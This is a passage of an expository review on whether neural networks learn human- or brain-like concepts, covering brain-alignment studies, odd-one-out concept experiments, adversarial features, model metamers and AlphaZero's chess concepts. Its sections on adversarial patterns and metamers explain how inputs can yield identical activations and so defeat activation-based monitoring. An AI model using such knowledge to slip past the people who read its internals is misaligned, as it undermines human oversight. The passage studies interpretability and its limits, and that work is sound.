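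At first sight, a close match based on ten dimensions is hard to square with networks full of units that the brain cannot predict. Mineault explains that the measures give different weight to variance. Suppose a layer has 1,000 independent dimensions. The brain shares ten of them, with a variance of 100 each, while the other 990 are private, with a variance of 1 each. RSA compares distances between images. If activations follow a bell curve, each dimension affects the variation in squared distances in proportion to the square of its variance σᵢ², and the ten shared dimensions account for

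$$\frac{\sum_{\mathrm{shared}}\sigma_i^4}{\sum_{\mathrm{all}}\sigma_i^4}=\frac{10\times100^2}{10\times100^2+990\times1^2}\approx0.99$$

If the brain had only those ten dimensions, its squared distances would correlate with the network's at about 0.995, and the network would predict the brain perfectly. But the brain could predict only 1% of the network's dimensions. Individual units usually mix many dimensions, and the shared ones hold 1,000 of the total variance of 1,990, so the brain would explain about half of the variance in a typical unit. The numbers are invented, but they show that a network can share a few dimensions with the brain and have many more of its own.

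The remainder could matter despite its low variance, because a dimension that hardly changes across ordinary photographs could determine how a network responds to an unusual one.

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) trained a family of vision transformers without labels, varying the model, the training and the type of data separately. They then compared the networks with fMRI and magnetic recordings of people's brains. Unlike comparisons between finished networks, this design can establish which conditions make a network more brain-like. In a follow-up, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues conclude that networks and brains may represent similar content but probably learn it in fundamentally different ways.

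*The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, November 2026) tested convergence on brain recordings less directly. It compared 14 networks trained on electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp, with each other and with vision and language models. The EEG networks received recordings of six people watching 180 minutes of the television series *The Big Bang Theory*, and the vision and language models received the same scenes or captions.

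EEG networks that captured more of the signal's standard properties had representations more similar to those of EEG networks with other designs. This held for both nearest-neighbour overlap and centred kernel alignment (CKA), after a form of null calibration suited to recordings that change slowly over time. Larger networks were not consistently better. The more capable EEG networks matched language models more closely on CKA but not on nearest-neighbour overlap. Gröger and colleagues found the reverse between vision and language.

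This supports the idea that capable networks find common structure in brain recordings. It doesn't show that networks trained on pictures or text grow more like the brain, because an EEG network is trained on brain recordings. With only six participants and one television series, the differences between the measures may also be unreliable.

### Language models and the size effect

For language, most researchers have people listen to or read a story in an fMRI scanner, give the same words to a language model, and fit the same kind of linear map. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 recent studies, 22 of which used such a map. Several found that larger models predicted brain activity better. In one, by Antonello and colleagues, each tenfold increase in model size improved the fit by about the same amount.

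Larger models also supply more numbers to the regression, which can improve its predictions even if the models have learned nothing. Lin and colleagues tested this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same design and width. Once they removed what the untrained models could already predict, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Gröger and colleagues found the same kind of problem in comparisons between artificial networks.

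The amount of training text may also matter less than expected. Hosseini and colleagues found that language models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. Further gains in predicting the next word did not improve the match. Word prediction explains only part of the match, however. Merlin and Toneva still found some agreement in the brain's language regions after controlling for prediction accuracy and information about individual words.

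Training on a wider range of tasks has given mixed results. Aw and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions matched the brain 6% better on average, but Gao and colleagues found no significant benefit after accounting for model size.

López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence as a whole supports convergence between brains and language models. That conclusion seems too strong. The studies show that language models and brains resemble each other in some ways, but once width is controlled for, there is little firm evidence that the resemblance grows with size.

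Researchers can also train models directly to resemble the brain. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes "brain-tuning", which adjusts a trained language model so that its representations better match recorded brain activity. But when Meek and colleagues tuned models on brain recordings of people making moral judgements, neither the match with the brain nor performance on moral questions consistently improved.

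### Prediction and understanding

Neuroscientists disagree about whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether an explanation has to include the body. Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated both questions in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in November 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that networks trained on vast amounts of brain data will keep improving, as language models did.

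Mineault argues that we should expect convergence by default, which makes the differences between capable networks and brains the most interesting thing to study. He thinks the vision results rule out an exact version of the Platonic hypothesis, under which neuroscientists could wait for AI to improve and then study the AI, because networks have explained about half of the variance in IT for ten years and larger datasets show no sign of closing the gap. The remaining differences could reveal constraints particular to the brain or the source of its robustness.

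The argument for including the body in models is that it shapes what the brain does. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* emphasises feedback, biomechanics and modularity as features of animal intelligence that many models leave out. For example, an animal that can't make out an object may move its head, which changes what it sees. A network that classifies still photographs can't do this. On this view, a model could predict the brain's response to every photograph in an experiment and still miss much of what the visual system is for.

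A close match with the brain would not be enough for an overseer to understand a network. A network that predicted every neuron in IT perfectly could be as hard to interpret as IT itself. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) notes that earlier models built around particular mathematically interpretable features consistently fell short in predicting large-scale neural activity. The models that replaced them predict better but are harder to explain.

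A network also doesn't have to resemble the brain for people to understand it. Linsley and colleagues found that some networks use watermarks to recognise objects. People don't normally do this, but they can understand "there is a watermark in the corner" and predict how a network that relies on the watermark will respond if someone crops it out.

Dimensions that predict brain activity may still tend to be easier for people to interpret. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) finds that dimensions common to many vision models predict activity in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex well and are easier to interpret than dimensions specific to one model. The shared dimensions are therefore a sensible place for an overseer to start, but a network can also base its decisions on dimensions specific to it.

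## Do models group things as people do?

Researchers can test whether a network groups things as people do by giving both the same choices about similarity. This test is more direct than comparing the network with brain recordings, which show only whether its activity can predict a brain's. The answer matters to overseers because they usually name a feature by looking at the things it groups together.

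### From choices to dimensions

When people choose the odd one out of three objects, as in Hebart and colleagues' experiment, the third object affects how they compare the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk. People might pair them if the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, because milk has more in common with wine.

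Seeing each object in many contexts lets researchers work out which properties people are using. They give each object *i* a list of weights xᵢ, none of them negative, and model the probability that someone pairs *i* with *j* and rejects *k* as

$$P(\{i,j\}\mid i,j,k)=\frac{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}+e^{x_i\cdot x_k}+e^{x_j\cdot x_k}}$$

A program adjusts the weights until the predicted choices fit the real ones, and a penalty on large weights removes dimensions that barely improve the predictions. Because no weight is negative, each dimension measures how much of some property an object has. Researchers then name each dimension after what its highest-scoring objects have in common.

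Suppose there are two dimensions, food and drink. Tomato has weights (1.5, 0), milk (1, 1.5), wine (0.5, 1.5) and table (0, 0). With table as the third object, the model gives a 69% chance of pairing tomato and milk. With wine instead, that chance falls to 20%, and the chance of pairing milk and wine is 70%. These invented weights show how fixed properties can produce choices that change with context.

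### What language models put together

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), Du, Fu and colleagues collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from each of two models. GPT-3.5 received the names and short descriptions of the objects, and Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the pictures. The researchers fitted 66 dimensions to each model's choices, the same number already found for people.

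| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices predicted from the dimensions | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Highest achievable, given inconsistent answers | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects placed in the right broad category | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |

The top two rows show how predictable each system's own choices are, and only the last row compares the models with people. All three systems had dimensions for animals, food and technology. People also had dimensions for white, red, black and tubular things, while the models had narrower categories, such as headwear, livestock and frozen treats. Some of these differences were only in how finely a system divides things. For example, people had one dimension for fluids, while Gemini had one for fluids and another for containers.

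GPT-3.5 received no pictures, so its lack of colour dimensions is unsurprising. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found the same kind of gap when comparing language models with people's ratings of about 4,442 words. But Gemini received the pictures and still had no dimension for red or black.

Both of Du and colleagues' models are several generations old, and the study tested only their answers. With open models, the researchers could compare answers with activations. For the vision-language model Qwen2-VL, similarities based on its answers correlated with people's at 0.70, and those based on its activations at 0.42. The two sets correlated with each other at 0.38. For the text model Llama 3.1, answers and activations matched people about equally well, at 0.51 and 0.49. A model can therefore answer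 much as a person would while the distances between its activations follow a different pattern, and someone inspecting the activations would be working with those distances.

How closely a model's concepts match people's can also depend on the task used to measure them. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) estimated a language model's concepts from lists of features, odd-one-out choices and direct ratings of pairs. The estimate from the model's odd-one-out choices explained 80% of the variation in distances estimated from people's odd-one-out choices, while the estimate from its ratings explained 14%. People's concepts had much the same structure whichever task the researchers used. Newer models may be more consistent, but a good match on one task does not establish that a model has a stable concept behind its answers.

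### Where vision models depart from people

Language models seem to miss some of the visual properties people notice, whereas vision models tend to rely on such properties too much. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* cites an earlier comparison by Mahner and colleagues, who used a similar method to recover dimensions from a small set of vision networks. Visual properties dominated these dimensions, while people relied more on meaning. The networks' dimensions looked easy to interpret, but comparing them directly with people's showed substantial differences that someone naming the dimensions from a few typical pictures could have missed.

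In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found that a vision model's training data and objective affected how well it matched people's similarity judgements, while its size and architecture had essentially no effect. Networks represented food and animals well, but not royal or sports-related objects. Applying a linear transformation to a network's activations improved the match considerably, and a transformation learned from one set of human judgements also helped on two others. The networks therefore already held much of the relevant information but weighted it differently than people do.

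*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) later turned this into a training method. The researchers transformed a large vision model's activations to fit people's odd-one-out choices. The resulting "teacher" predicted 61.7% of new choices, close to the ceiling of about 67%. They used it to label a much larger set of ImageNet photograph triplets, including how uncertain each choice was, and then trained other vision models to reproduce those labels.

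To test the results, they collected new human judgements at three levels of detail. Some triplets contained broadly different things, some contained things from one category, and others combined two things from one category with one from another. The table gives the range of scores across models. Guessing would score 33%.

| Triplets | Before training | After training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
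| Broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Things from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

A model's accuracy can be higher than the rate at which people agree with each other, because the correct answer is the majority's choice and individuals often choose differently.

Before this training, the models recognised category boundaries well, but on broad comparisons one standard image classifier did little better than guessing. It placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Similarly, Gröger and colleagues found that vision and language models agreed on an item's neighbours but much less on larger distances. Two later Gemini models, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better vision models before the extra training, so adding language had not closed the gap.

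After training, the models represented lizards as more similar to other animals. On broad comparisons, the correlation between the models' uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. The models were also better at recognising a category from a single labelled example in 32 of 40 tests, and they became more similar to one another.

This result is encouraging for overseers, because a fairly small amount of human data can make a model's broad categories more like people's without making the model worse. But it counts against the idea that capable networks learn our categories on their own, since the researchers had to add that structure. The tests used photographs of ordinary things, so the trained models may still group unusual things differently than people do.

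### Dimensions that recur in 162 models

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* asks which properties vision models share, using 162 of them and 22,248 photographs of everyday objects. For each model, the researchers took the activations z just before the output and converted the distances between pictures into similarities from 0 to 1. They then looked for 50 non-negative dimensions that would reproduce the whole table of similarities:

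$$S_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad S\approx WW^{\top},\quad W\ge 0$$

Here σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and each column of W lists every picture's score on one dimension. To compare two models, the researchers paired their dimensions one to one, choosing the pairing with the best overall match. A dimension's universality is its average match across the other 161 models, corrected for chance. It would be 1 if the dimension reappeared perfectly in every other model.

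None of the 8,100 dimensions came close to that, with scores ranging from almost zero to 0.54. Repeating the analysis on a single model typically gave a match of 0.84, so even the most universal dimension reached only about two-thirds of a realistic maximum. Most models had some widely shared dimensions and some largely unique ones.

The researchers then showed people the 64 highest-scoring pictures for each of 1,059 representative dimensions. Participants said whether the pictures shared a meaning, an appearance, both or neither. For 78% of the least universal dimensions, the usual answer was "neither". The same was true of 4% of the most universal dimensions, while 80% were usually judged to share a meaning, with or without a shared appearance. Raters disagreed fairly often about individual dimensions, but measures that used no human ratings showed the same pattern. For example, word embeddings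 of the object names predicted the universal dimensions better than the others, while simple image statistics did not.

The labels might have reflected the choice of layer, because a classifier's last layers have to separate categories. At three earlier depths, the more universal dimensions were again easier to interpret, although fewer of them concerned meaning.

Models with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting people's odd-one-out choices (a correlation of 0.76) and activity in macaque inferior temporal cortex (0.74). When the researchers split each model's dimensions in half, the more universal half predicted 42% of human choices and the other half 37%, against 33% for guessing. After Muttenthaler and colleagues' training, eight of the nine models examined had become more universal, which suggests that making a model more human-like also makes it more like other models.

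This is some of the best evidence that vision models share with people what they share with each other. It is not evidence that models converge as they get larger or more accurate, because universality barely correlated with model size (0.08) or ImageNet accuracy (−0.04).

The study also examined why some dimensions recur, and concluded that no single choice of architecture, objective or data explains it. The evidence for this is limited, because several of the comparisons involved only nine to twelve models and could have missed real effects. Task had a large effect among 23 networks that differed only in task. Networks that classified objects and scenes had the most universal dimensions, and those that did low-level image processing had the least universal. In another comparison, a network trained only on faces scored 0.06, while similar networks trained on varied objects scored about 0.10.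 The study acknowledges that its models were mostly built for tasks people find useful, so Kulveit's explanation, that similar training pressures produce the agreement, remains possible.

Another reason for caution is that a network's architecture and the statistics of photographs can produce agreement between networks before any learning takes place. Untrained networks shared dimensions with each other about as strongly (0.22 on average) as trained networks did (0.20), though the untrained networks' shared dimensions were very different and had no relation to brain activity.

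### The dimensions that do not recur

When the researchers removed dimensions one at a time, the universal ones mattered no more to a model's table of similarities than those specific to one model. The correlation between universality and importance was 0.01. An overseer who looked only at the dimensions people can interpret would miss a large part of what makes two pictures similar for that model.

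The study measured how the other dimensions affect similarities between pictures, not how they affect the model's answers, so it does not show that they drive the model's decisions. A dimension can strongly affect these similarities and still have no effect on a later layer's output.

A dimension rated "neither" may still be meaningful, because raters saw only its highest-scoring pictures. The method adds up non-negative parts, so it cannot separate features in superposition, and one confusing dimension might be several simple ones mixed together. The matching rule may also underestimate what models share. If one model has a dimension for animals and another has separate dimensions for mammals and birds, the rule can pair "animals" with only one of them. This could explain some low scores, but not why people found most of the low-scoring dimensions uninterpretable, since a dimension for birds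 would be easy to interpret.

In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) showed people what a feature responds to and asked them to predict where it would be active in a new picture. Features from models trained without labels, and from large general-purpose vision models, were consistently harder to predict than features from models trained on human labels. How easily people can interpret a vision model may therefore depend partly on whether it was trained on human categories, and developers have increasingly trained vision models without them.

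### Patterns people cannot see

All these comparisons use ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) showed that networks can classify such photographs using patterns that people do not notice.

They distinguished between features that are useful and features that are also robust. Suppose a classifier has to separate two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robust if this remains true after the worst small change δ that an attacker could make to the picture:

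$$\text{useful: }\ \mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]>0,\qquad \text{robust: }\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

A feature that is useful but not robust helps on real photographs, yet a change too small for people to see can reverse it.

To test whether such features are enough for classification, the researchers took photographs from ten categories and altered each one very slightly until a trained network put it in a different, randomly chosen category. They labelled each photograph with its new category, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", and trained a new network from scratch on thousands of these pictures. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person. Yet the new network correctly classified about 63% of unaltered photographs, where guessing would score 10%.

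A stricter version of the experiment labelled every image with the next category on the list, so that every dog was labelled, say, a frog. Anything the new network learned from the visible dog would lead it to the wrong answer. It still scored about 44%, so the invisible patterns must have carried information about the categories.

Two networks can therefore agree with each other and with people on which photographs show cats, while relying partly on something no person would call a cat. An overseer who tested a "cat" feature only on ordinary photographs would have no reason to suspect this.

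Later work narrowed the claim. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial changes that contained no useful pattern, so some of them are just errors. Li and colleagues found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) that these fragile features were largely useless to networks trained without labels. The features may therefore reflect one way of training more than they reflect the world, which would help explain why Linsley and colleagues could make networks more brain-like by training them to use the same parts of a picture as people.

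Another approach makes an attacker's changes to a picture more meaningful to people. In *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (2024), Fort and Lakshminarayanan gave a classifier the same picture at several resolutions at once, so an attacker had to find a change that worked at all of them. To turn a cloud into a mountain, the attack drew a dark outline and left the white areas as snow. To turn an elephant into a dinosaur, it coloured the animal green and added spikes.

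If this held in general, people could learn a network's concept of a mountain by looking at an attack. But Zhang and colleagues soon designed stronger attacks that removed most of the classifier's apparent robustness. The original attacks had failed partly because the method hid the information they relied on. Those attacks did change images in meaningful ways, but they may have missed other changes that would also fool the classifier. Training at several resolutions seems to make a network's concepts more like people's without removing the fragile patterns.

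### Inputs a network cannot tell apart

An adversarial change leaves a picture looking the same to people but alters a network's response to it. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for the reverse, stimuli that differ to people but produce the same response in a network. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that look identical, such as two mixtures of light that appear as the same yellow.

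To make a metamer for a network, the researchers recorded a layer's activations for a natural picture or sound. They started from noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activations, then checked that the network still gave the same answer. When they matched one of the later layers, people often could not recognise the metamer at all.

This is a serious problem for anyone who monitors a network by reading its activations. If a meaningless pattern and a photograph of a dog produce the same activations in a layer, any label computed from that layer will be the same for both. The label "dog" would be right for every real photograph but would not describe everything the network groups under it.

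Other networks often failed to recognise a model's metamers too, so most of these blind spots were not common to all networks. The metamers that other networks did recognise tended to be the ones people recognised. This fits the study of 162 models, in which the dimensions shared by more models were also more humanlike. Training networks to resist adversarial changes made their metamers easier for people to recognise, but people still recognised them less reliably than the networks did. Networks that did well on standard comparisons with the brain did not necessarily have more recognisable metamers.

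More recent work places part of the gap in low-level processing. *MAME*, which uses people's responses to guide the search for metamers, finds that people and networks differ there but agree fairly well on high-level features. That is surprising because early visual processing in the brain inspired the design of these networks. One suggested reason is that the first layer of ResNet50, a widely used network, has filters that cover only 7 by 7 pixels and none that detect broad, gradual changes in brightness.

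### More abstract comparisons

Recognising that two pictures both show dogs is easier than recognising that two pairs of shapes are related in the same way. In a match-to-sample task, the participant sees one item and chooses which of several others goes with it. *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* gave such tasks to more than 200 trained networks, macaques, adults and children from the United States, and Tsimane people from Bolivia. The tasks concerned the meaning of pictures, the regularity of shapes and relations between items.

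As the task became more abstract, both the networks' and the macaques' choices differed more from those of human adults. The study suggests that networks that fail to behave like people may resemble earlier stages of development or evolution, rather than having a fundamentally different kind of mind. But networks and macaques could differ from adult humans for different reasons. Architecture, size, training and the use of language all affected how human a network's choices were, whereas Muttenthaler and colleagues had found in 2022 that size and architecture hardly affected judgements about everyday objects.

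Some of the apparent difference between models and people may come from comparing the wrong layer. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* finds that networks of various designs and sizes can match people's perception of shapes well, but that the layer that matches best varies. It was always the last layer in convolutional networks, but a middle one in vision transformers trained on pictures with text. Using only the final layer of those transformers would therefore underestimate the match.

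The networks in the match-to-sample study also shared internal similarities with every human group, even on tasks where the networks and people chose differently. A network may therefore represent items much as people do but apply a different rule when choosing between them. An overseer who found familiar concepts inside such a network could predict fairly well which objects it treats as alike, but much less well what it would do on tasks that depend on how those objects are related.

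## What systems trained without human explanations have learned

Nearly all the networks compared so far learned from photographs people took or text people wrote, so any human concepts in them may have come from people. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess without seeing any human games. It started with random weights and the rules, played against itself, and became stronger than the best human players. If it represents something like king safety, it must have learned that through play.

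### Familiar ideas in a self-taught player

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. The search uses these outputs to try out sequences of moves and replies, then picks a move. During training, the network learns to predict which moves the search will favour and who will win.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested the network for ideas that chess players already have. They took formulas for king safety, mobility and similar properties from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops. For each concept *c*, they fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations z_d in layer *d*, to as many as 100,000 positions from human games:

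$$\min_{w}\ \sum_x \big(w^{\top}z_d(x)-c(x)\big)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

The penalty λ pushes most of the weights to zero. For yes-or-no concepts, they used a version that outputs a probability.

The probes recovered many of the concepts in new positions with high but not perfect accuracy. Probes fitted to the raw board or to an untrained network usually did much worse, so training had made the concepts easier to recover from AlphaZero's network. Accuracy often stayed low for about the first 32,000 training steps. After that, it rose quickly across the early layers and levelled off around the middle of the network.

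The team also tried to predict AlphaZero's estimate of a game's result using only the difference in the number of each kind of piece. After 128,000 training steps, the fitted weights were close to the values beginners learn, in which a queen is worth about nine pawns. Mobility and king safety began to matter later than material. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, described much the same order after watching games between successive versions, without having seen these results. He said that the version from 16,000 steps misjudged exchanges of pieces, and that the one from 64,000 steps beat its predecessor mainly because it understood attacks on the king.

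AlphaZero had no human games to copy, so copying can't explain why it has human concepts. Kulveit's broader explanation, shared pressures, could still account for them. People and AlphaZero play the same game with the same goal, and anyone who wants to win at chess has reason to keep track of material. Chess also has a small, exact set of rules, so there may be fewer good ways to describe a chess position than to describe things in most other subjects.

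The match was also incomplete. AlphaZero's agreement with Stockfish about threats rose and then fell as AlphaZero became stronger. When McGrath and colleagues split the activations into parts without using human labels, they could not explain most of the parts in the later layers. The probes may also overstate the match in positions that arise only when AlphaZero plays itself, because the test positions came from human games.

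Separate training runs did not always produce the same preferences. In a well-known position from the Ruy Lopez opening, experts consider two replies about equally good. Two runs resulted in a probability of roughly 90% for one reply, and two others resulted in a probability between 85% and 90% for the other. The networks may still have learned the same concepts, but the difference shows that the rules of chess don't fully determine what a strong player learns.

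### Searching for concepts people lack

Probes can only find concepts that somebody thought to test. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that no chess player had named. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task, and they assume that AlphaZero represents each one as a direction in activation space.

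The researchers began their search with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo rating scale, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the other. The difference between them probably reflected something AlphaZero had learned late in training, which was therefore less likely to be basic.

For each position, the researchers compared the line of play that the search chose with a clearly worse one that it had considered and rejected. Let z⁺_t and z⁻_t be a layer's activations after *t* moves of the chosen and the rejected line. They looked for the vector *v* that solves

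$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v^{\top}z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v^{\top}z_t^{-}\ \text{ for all } t\le T$$

The constraint requires the concept to be at least as strong in the chosen line as in the rejected one after every move. The objective keeps the vector sparse, so it uses few neurons. A vector of zeros would satisfy the constraint, so a working version needs some margin between the two lines.

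Suppose a layer had only two neurons, and subtracting their activations in the rejected line from those in the chosen line gave (2, −1) after the first move and (1, 0.5) after the second. With a required margin of 1, the solution is *v* = (1, 0). It gives zero weight to the second neuron, which was more active in the rejected line after the first move. In AlphaZero, each layer the team searched has 16,384 neurons, so a single comparison leaves many possible vectors. Adding rejected lines that branch off later in the game reduces the number.

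When a plan aimed to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. Once they had a vector, they searched for other positions in which it separated the chosen line from a rejected one in the same way, and used these as examples of the concept.

Many of the vectors were useless because some represented ideas people already had and others applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove them.

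One filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. The researchers trained it to imitate the final version on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. They kept a concept only if this training helped the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

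The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's network on positions from its own games and on positions from grandmasters' games, and found the main directions along which the activations varied in each set. If u^a_i are the directions from AlphaZero's games and u^h_i those from human games, the novelty of a concept is

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\rVert^2$$

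A positive score means that the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstruct the concept better. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions *k* they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter. About 1.7% of the original vectors passed both filters.

The novelty score is a fairly indirect measure of what people know. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and the grandmasters' games 7,857, a difference of about 5%. But the network trained only on its own games, which might make its activations more varied on positions like those. A grandmaster may also understand an idea that rarely appears in recorded games, perhaps because opponents avoid the positions where it would work.

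### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with no overlap between players. They first solved four puzzles for each concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers didn't tell them which puzzles belonged together or describe the concepts. The players had to learn each concept from examples, whereas Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would use an invented word to convey it.

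An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

A puzzle for one concept shows how unfamiliar the ideas could be. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, inviting Black to drive it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king, so the detour is useful even though it looks like a waste of time. White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, nine points for six by the usual count, and still have the better position. The same sacrifice loses if the king's defence has not been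 weakened.

The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats for long-term goals, but they admit it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles have in common. If human-legible means that examples let a person predict what a feature does, two out of four is a weak pass. Nobody has yet described the concept precisely.

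All four players improved, but the sample was small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least eight of the ten concepts that changed would show gains about 5.5% of the time. The researchers call the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept statistically significant, but their standard error of 0.12 is hard to reconcile with their other figures. If each concept counts as one observation, eight gains, three ties and two losses that average 0.85 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain would still be up to 2.7 standard errors above zero, so some improvement probably occurred.

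The study had no control group, so what the players learned is less certain. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster might have learned only to expect a quiet or strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and reply that top players already look for such moves. A second group could have settled the question by studying AlphaZero's solutions for different concepts before taking the same final test. If that group had improved as much, it would have shown that the players had picked up AlphaZero's general style and that the individual concepts had added little.

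The experiment with the student network makes this possibility more plausible. Students trained on examples of one concept also improved on random positions, and by more than students trained on random positions did, so the examples were apparently good training for chess in general. Students learned the concept faster than they improved on random positions, which suggests that they also learned something specific, but the researchers have no comparable result for people.

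### Orbits without gravity

Nobody knows exactly which concepts a perfect chess player would use. Planetary motion is better understood. Kepler described orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus, and Newton later explained them with a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. One might expect a network that learned to predict orbits to find this law too.

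Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions in new systems explained more than 99.99% of the variance. The team then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. Its force predictions for the planets of our own solar system were poor even after it had seen 1% of the true forces.

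They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When a comparison model received the true masses, velocities and relative positions, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

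Vafa and colleagues used this kind of further training because they wanted to know which concepts a network relies on when it learns something new. Probes show only that the information is present. In their general test, they repeatedly train a network on small, made-up tasks in which the right answer depends only on the true state φ(x) of an input *x*, such as the arrangement of pieces on a board. Writing m(x) for the trained network's answer, they measure

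$$P\big(m(x)=m(x')\mid \varphi(x)=\varphi(x')\big)\quad\text{and}\quad P\big(m(x)\neq m(x')\mid \varphi(x)\neq\varphi(x')\big)$$

The first is high if the network treats inputs with the same state alike, and the second is high if it tells different states apart.

They applied the test to networks trained on the board game Othello, which chose legal moves about 90% of the time or more. A transformer trained on the game scored 0.70 and 0.62. The same architecture without Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game had not made the network more inclined to use the board when it learned new tasks.

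The networks were more likely to give the same answer for two different boards if both allowed the same legal moves. When the researchers trained one network to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces on the wrong squares but still got the set of legal moves right. It had kept the information its original task required. A person would see the board as the obvious concept and work out the legal moves from it.

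### Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that the failure came partly from how the orbit model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own list of numbers, random at first. The network had to learn that neighbouring bins were close together in space. It learned this only roughly, so it could hardly have found a law that depends on distance.

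Liu and colleagues gave their transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training, so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. Newton's law needs only two, because over a short time step Δt the next position is approximately

$$r_{t+1}\approx 2r_t-r_{t-1}-\Delta t^2\,\frac{GM\,r_t}{\lVert r_t\rVert^3}$$

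The first two terms continue the planet's current motion, and the last adds the sun's pull. *G* is the gravitational constant and *M* is the sun's mass.

| Past positions available | Force, variance explained by a probe | Shape of the ellipse, variance explained by a probe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

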